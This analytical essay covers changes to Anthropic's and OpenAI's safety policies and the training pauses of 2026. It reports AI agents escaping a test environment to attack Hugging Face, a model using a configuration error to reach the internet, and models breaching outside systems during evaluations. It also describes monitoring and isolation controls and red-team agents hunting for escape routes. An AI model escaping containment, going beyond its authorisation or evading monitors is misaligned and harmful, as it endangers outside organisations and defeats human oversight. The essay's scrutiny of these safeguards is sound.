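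In this scenario, nothing would require Anthropic to delay by even a day. Under Appendix A, it would not clearly be in the lead, because a rival would soon have a similar model. It couldn't show that all its competitors were careful, because this one wasn't, and the rival would have no better safeguard to copy. Anthropic would have to report that it had departed from its plan to maintain ASL-3 protections, and two executives would have to explain why the benefits of continuing justified the risk.

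Anthropic might well still stop under version 3.0, and it might have used the footnote under version 2.2. But if nobody at the company makes a decision about the rival, the pause continues under version 2.2, while work continues under version 3.0.

If the nearest rival were two years behind, both policies would require Anthropic to stop until it had repaired the flaw.

### When marginal risk carries the decision

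Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure when it judges that models like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to the risk from its rivals. In the Risk Report, it must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If this argument about marginal risk plays "a major role", the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

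This gives the Trust more power, because under the old footnote Anthropic needed only to consult the Trust and get the board's approval before lowering a safeguard. Mowshowitz counts such veto points, along with the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, among the few parts of the policy that matter most.

But the executives can avoid the veto by relying on a different argument. In the invented case, they could claim that the model's value for safety research outweighs the danger of theft. Because that argument is about benefits rather than rivals, the two of them could approve the report alone. The policy doesn't define "major", and it leaves judgement calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two executives.

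### Four revisions and a moving threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Version 3.4 seems to have remained in force until at least mid-November, when Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quoted its wording as the current policy.

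In version 3.1, Anthropic added that the commitments in Appendix A "do not preclude us from taking cautionary action" elsewhere, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic fairly called this a clarification, since version 3.0 did not forbid a voluntary pause. The addition may help an employee who wants to propose a pause, but it creates hardly any duty, because Anthropic would comply even if it considered a pause and rejected it.

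The more consequential changes concern the threshold for automated research. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1, either of two conditions was enough. The first was that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was that AI progress reached double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and that automation was a plausible cause of much of the doubling, in a way that meant the trend "could lead" to still faster progress.

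As before, a doubled rate means two years' growth in one, so a normal 9-fold yearly increase in effective scale would have to become 81-fold. Version 3.4 added another baseline, the fastest progress Anthropic had seen without significant AI help over at least three model generations. If that were, hypothetically, 12-fold a year, the rate would now have to reach 144-fold. Further acceleration must also now seem "likely", not just possible.

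Anthropic also said the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall rate was constant or falling for other reasons. The company explained that it wants to detect the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors at an increasing pace. The revised test suits that purpose. But the same threshold defines "highly capable", so a stricter test also postpones the point at which Anthropic could be required to delay or get an outside review.

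Some of the other changes strengthened outside scrutiny. Version 3.2 let the Trust request a review of any Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new weapons, which a model now crosses if it can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists on a well-resourced team. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made a redaction. But it also narrows the guaranteed audience for the full report from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, which leaves fewer people able to notice that a public report omits something important.

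### The threshold in November 2026

Anthropic announced in a November filing for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

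Outside evidence makes the finding plausible but doesn't settle it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR used the private report's figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97, just short of double, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's broader estimate as roughly double the earlier pace, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, which is wide enough that the answer depends heavily on who interprets it. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who interpreted the evidence as showing that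 Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

It is unclear whether the finding made Appendix A applicable. The day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. But the appendix also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The filing relies on future models without identifying them or stating when Anthropic expects them. Even if one is imminent, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has the required evidence about its rivals. In the filing, Anthropic says only that it is evaluating the implications.

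Outsiders can't settle the question either. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against the RSP. At the end of November, the company put off early training of its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a proactive step. His description makes the delay sound more like a choice than a duty under Appendix A.

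### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one developer paused while others trained and released models without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

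The company also thought that its original strategy had only partly worked. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes it admitting that some of its hopes for the policy had come true and "others have not". According to Mowshowitz's summary, the policy had led to stronger safeguards and to similar frameworks elsewhere. Mowshowitz adds that developers and governments had not agreed on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and that government action had been painfully slow. Anthropic had made its strict promise hoping it would become a rule for all developers, but no one had imposed it on its competitors.

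Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, advocated the new version. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. The change was a smaller reversal for Karnofsky than for the company, because he joined after Anthropic had made the commitments, and his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment had already proposed an escape clause for a developer whose rivals did not cooperate.

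Another reason, unrelated to rivals, is that a company that must stop when it finds a dangerous capability has a motive not to find it, as Williams and Freund record. Anthropic's conduct in November fits this argument to some extent. It declared the threshold met based on forecasts, and it might have been slower to do so if the declaration had automatically stopped its training. But companies about to sell shares also have legal reasons to be frank about risks, so the filing is weak evidence for the argument. The public also gains less from a candid finding if nothing has to stop as a result.

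The collective-action argument doesn't justify the whole change. It supports an exception for when a careless rival is close, which the old policy already had. It gives no clear reason for letting Anthropic continue when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. A narrower revision could have kept the halt as the default and made the exception easier to use.

The Indian Express reported the change in the context of Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which escalated the same day. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. Those limits are in the company's usage policies, and nothing in the article suggests that the department asked for changes to the RSP.

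### How unconditional the old promise was

In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that its previous policy committed it to reduce absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This describes the original 2023 policy well, since that policy's only exception was for an extreme emergency.

Anthropic called its old promise unconditional, which is a less accurate description of the policy that version 3.0 replaced. That policy's ordinary rule ignored rivals, but from October 2024 a footnote had let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer lacked them. Executives could also avoid a halt by deciding that interim measures were good enough. Calling the promise unconditional made the new policy look like the only way to take competitors into account.

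Some accounts of the change also present as new something close to what the footnote already allowed with the board's approval. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had dropped its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". The February change went further by letting Anthropic carry on before any rival had released or even finished such a model, and without having to establish that the rival was careless.

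### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic did not break the old rule in the ordinary sense. It says the situation it feared had not arisen, and its critics don't allege that it was ignoring a required pause when it rewrote the policy. Every version let the board change the policy after consulting the Trust, so readers could see that the company might revise it.

In his first post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 1 April, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on when making important decisions. He adds that withdrawing even a promise that was never a hard commitment has negative consequences, however good the company's reasons. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but does not think this spares it those consequences.

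Anthropic had given people grounds to rely on the promise. It called the policy a public commitment in the text itself and singled out the promise to pause when it described the policy to the British government, and its employee Evan Hubinger publicly defended the approach. A reader who studied the amendment clause might have discounted all this. But Mowshowitz has the better argument on that point, because people don't normally take an amendment clause to mean that a company will remove the central promise before it is tested.

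Mowshowitz expects the change to damage trust between labs, and between labs and governments. That damage matters more for Anthropic than for a company that never wanted coordination, because Anthropic tries to reassure careful rivals in Appendix A. A rival deciding whether to slow down has to believe that Anthropic would then do the same, and it has now seen the company withdraw a similar promise. Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He exaggerates slightly, since the rules on approval and outside review are definite requirements, though the same board can amend those too.

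He also reports a test from Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy. Wildeford would consider Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance largely a failure if the company does not meet its own recommendations, at least while it is ahead of its rivals. A commenter who writes as aysja said much the same would follow if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause. Wildeford's test is useful because outsiders can apply it without deciding whether February's decision was a betrayal. They can use later Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to discuss whether it meets its recommendations.

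The argument resumed in October, when Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, included the withdrawn commitment in a list of nine complaints about the company. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that they were sacrifices. The list included support for California's SB 53, aggressive filtering of biological questions, and a delay to its Mythos model. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue to be careful, but weaker evidence about what it will do with its next model, because it now has public shareholders and its policy won't require it to wait if a careless rival is close behind.

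## The pauses of July to December 2026 and what set them off

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their work to improve their safeguards. Both had found that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. When OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to slow work on a model over cyber risks.

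The only way for outsiders to tell whether a clause required a pause or the company chose it is to compare the company's account with its published rules. In their public accounts, neither company gave a rival's conduct as a reason for starting or ending a pause.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | Clause that required it | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To secure research systems after the Hugging Face attack | None clearly | Nobody, for the pause itself |
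| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To gather more evidence of alignment | None clearly | Nobody, for the pause itself |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Varied by task | Possible Critical cyber capability | The Critical rule, on a cautious reading | Nobody, for the pause; outside groups were to test the model |
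| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet | Arguably, the rule on safeguards during development | METR and Redwood Research examined the research systems |
| OpenAI, from September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November | More time to meet safety standards | The rule on release, if OpenAI judged its safeguards insufficient | Anyone can see whether the model is available |
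| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | To improve alignment and security | None | Nobody, for the pause itself |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | None | Possibly its embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic, November | General release of some or all new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Misuse | None known | Anyone can see whether a model is available |

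### Two weeks in August

In July a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one.

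OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models meant for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and engineers used the time to attack and repair the research systems and extend the monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while staff used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. It stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

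No published clause clearly required the two-week pause. The 2025 Preparedness Framework restricts the release and large-scale internal use of a model with High capability in cybersecurity, but not its training. The halt on development begins at the Critical level, and OpenAI said that Astra, the model it suspected of reaching that level, had played no part in the attack.

Altman still presented the pause as keeping a promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment. In September OpenAI wrote that by pausing it had acted on its commitment to respond to unacceptable risks, "including by slowing or stopping" development or deployment. OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable and whether slowing down is enough. The commitment has no exception for rivals, but it is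 too loose for outsiders to tell when OpenAI has broken it.

The company also introduced a much more precise rule for stopping individual jobs. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. Few company frameworks have a rule this definite, with a deadline and a pause when staff are unsure. But the teams that decide all work for OpenAI, and "expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause".

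The new safeguards took considerable computation and engineering time. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. If these company figures are roughly right, the August measures were more than a public gesture.

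### Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

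OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the weights, and continued the rest. On 18 August many Astra jobs were still on hold, and the company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

The framework requires a halt at the Critical level only until OpenAI has written a safeguard standard. OpenAI acted sooner than required by stopping work before it had confirmed the capability, and it made each job wait for the new controls. But it didn't halt Astra's development as a whole, and a strict reader could say it should have done so until the new standard existed. The framework's text allows OpenAI to answer either that it had not yet confirmed the level or that its new requirements were the standard.

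On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as posing a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. The company began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first public warning.

A quick release fits an if-then commitment, provided the safeguards were ready. OpenAI said that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that only a small group would get the full cyber capabilities. It had also planned for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. But its framework gave none of them a veto, so OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release.

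### Eleven days in September

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October.

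Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, and used them to escape from isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is evidence that security had improved, but it doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit, or one that a stronger model would find.

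Outsiders could check more this time. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. They announced this in late October, about three weeks after training resumed. OpenAI may have known the results earlier, but the public could not use them to judge whether the restart was justified.

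Of all OpenAI's interruptions to training, this is the one its framework most plausibly required. The framework demands safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks of a Critical model even during development. OpenAI had just rated Astra Critical, and a model's escape through a simple mistake suggested that the company's research systems might not contain Astra either. But OpenAI could have argued that fixing the mistake was enough, because the framework doesn't specify how secure the systems must be.

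OpenAI had tested and repaired its systems before it resumed on 1 October, which was a better reason to restart than the arrival of a date. It was also trying to write more general conditions for continuing training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star".

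Altman had described the practice as more settled. In Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he says OpenAI already writes safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's existing safety cases are less rigorous than those of the aviation or nuclear industries, which it uses as a comparison. In that case, a safety case would not by itself show that a training run was safe to continue.

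### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unfinished framework

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

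OpenAI may have been obliged to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. If it had judged the model's risk unacceptable, releasing it would have broken the company's promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce. If it merely wanted a better model, the delay was voluntary. Outsiders would need OpenAI's internal assessment to know which was the case.

In the November post, OpenAI also says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before people outside the company can use it. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident that the model is aligned. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains access, the company depends more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

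This addresses a weakness of many halt clauses, which apply only shortly before release. But the reviews are internal, and OpenAI wrote that its advisory group "may" consider the results, with oversight from a board committee. The post gives nobody outside the company a say in whether a model advances.

The new rules are supposed to become part of a rewritten Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI had begun the rewrite because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. On 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. It is unclear whether the company has since published a finished version, or whether that version keeps the competitor clause.

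Two statements from OpenAI make the clause harder to defend. Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". At the end of November the company said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The 2025 clause requires OpenAI to confirm "rigorously" that its rivals lack safeguards. If it doesn't know what they do, it could not honestly claim to have confirmed this, except perhaps by testing a model they had released.

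### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay of the year began before the summer. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a large part of a several-month lead as a result.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to Axios, it had argued earlier that month that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two positions are compatible because a company can stop its riskiest exercises without stopping all development of a model. The word "pause"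 can also refer to a partial stop. OpenAI's two-week stop made headlines as a pause in training, although much of its research continued.

Anthropic then postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) described this and other steps Anthropic had taken on its own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, where he also proposed legislation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes his statement that the delay "was not caused by any safety incidents". Anthropic wanted to improve its security and alignment first, and would extend the delay if it was still dissatisfied in January.

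Dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities moved to security, monitoring, safeguards and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Anthropic also reported fixing over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and moved sensitive training to isolated clusters to make the weights harder to steal. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

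Anthropic's safety policy did not require the delay. Amodei describes the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral". Appendix A of the policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors are careful. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the essay, Amodei wrote that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A gap that small makes a clear lead unlikely.

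Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a software developer who doubts Anthropic's motives, notes that the company disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October. That was two weeks before it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, so the timing also makes it unlikely that the finding caused the delay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is about half the lead, without accounting for the research that continues during the pause. But the pause was much shorter than the delay to Mythos and affected only a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain.

 

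Anthropic also kept releasing products while it waited to train its next model. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, so customers saw no gap in releases.

Anthropic probably also held back general releases because of misuse, but it is uncertain how many models this covered. Freedom Bunker reports that the company stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Tech Trenches describes a hold on general release of "some newer models" until misuse classifiers improve. Such a hold would not necessarily prevent Anthropic from giving a model to selected customers.

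Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. This is mostly right, although Tech Trenches believes the company did move something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could in principle confirm the dates, but they could not decide when Anthropic's security is good enough to resume.

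### From pausing to pacing

Most of the year's appeals asked for a slower pace, a less definite request than a pause. In July employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. A September paper brought together scientists who had long warned about AI, including Hinton and Bengio, and senior figures from the developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

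Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on 12 September. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

Altman agreed and promised the same access at OpenAI, but said that by "pacing" he did not mean "stopping". He accepted that safety cases and monitoring would make progress slower than it could be. He thought labs could start without waiting for new laws or an antitrust exemption. He also thought the older frameworks had served their purpose but dealt mainly with finished models. That is a fair criticism of many of them, but not of Anthropic's original policy, under which training could be stopped if security measures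 were missing.

Later that month Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should not train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This goes further than a normal if-then commitment, because the developer would need evidence of safety before training began. OpenAI also wanted rules that would bind its competitors. It called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability and offered to work with other labs on voluntary standards in the meantime.

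On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed it because it encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that ignored an auditor's warning would risk only its reputation.

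### Two proposals on 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use, and before release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and could block their training or deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

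The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work. If each model helps build the next, then even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six and a 14-day wait 26. The legal definition of "much more capable" would matter a great deal, because a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

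Anthropic therefore does much less on its own than it wants the law to require of everyone. Its safety policy likewise separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI can be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". This promise has no exception for rivals, but it applies only if Anthropic concludes that nobody can build AI safely, and Amodei names no evidence that would lead the company to that conclusion. Inadequate safeguards that engineers could repair in a month would not trigger the promise.

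In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects the company to notice if it can't. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. This is a good question because only the first of Amodei's reasons depends on other countries. In January, Amodei had said he would prefer a pause if all competitors joined it.

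A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published a proposal. They called for a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

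They suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Regulators and rivals would then have a number to compare, which most capability thresholds lack.

But perplexity doesn't directly measure what a model can do or how it compares with people. Diario TI reports that Pachocki himself considers it hard to compare between labs and says it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, but they come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. The proposal also leaves out what the first limit would be, who would verify that labs kept to it and what would happen if one did not.

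Both proposals would apply conditions to every frontier developer, which removes much of the case for an exception for rivals. They differ most on who decides. Amodei would give public authorities or licensed testers the power to block a model, while Altman and Brockman rely on standards agreed between companies. A lab that did not join such an agreement could carry on as before.

### Replies and refusals

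Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office". He complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also said that large labs could keep others out through rules that only large labs can afford to follow. This second complaint is weaker, since the rules would apply only to frontier developers, but the first is harder to answer because an agency that can block a training run can also misuse that power or favour a company.

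Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that the rules would be too easy to satisfy. He supports audited risk reports but doubts that a law could stop a determined company from gaming them. He also says evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right about the access, the outsiders best placed to verify a pause may not see everything they need.

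Among other critics, The Washington Post observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models while calling for a slower pace, The Tribune reported. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a model that has passed its safety reviews may be fit to release while another waits, but it does show that the companies' pacing had little effect on their customers.

Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore did not stop a major rival from releasing new models, though the release dates don't show whether Google had slowed any training internally.

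Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Like the early safety frameworks, his position would let each company decide for itself when to wait.

Trump's refusal matters more for Amodei's proposal, which needs an act of Congress. The week he signed the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. A few days earlier he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".
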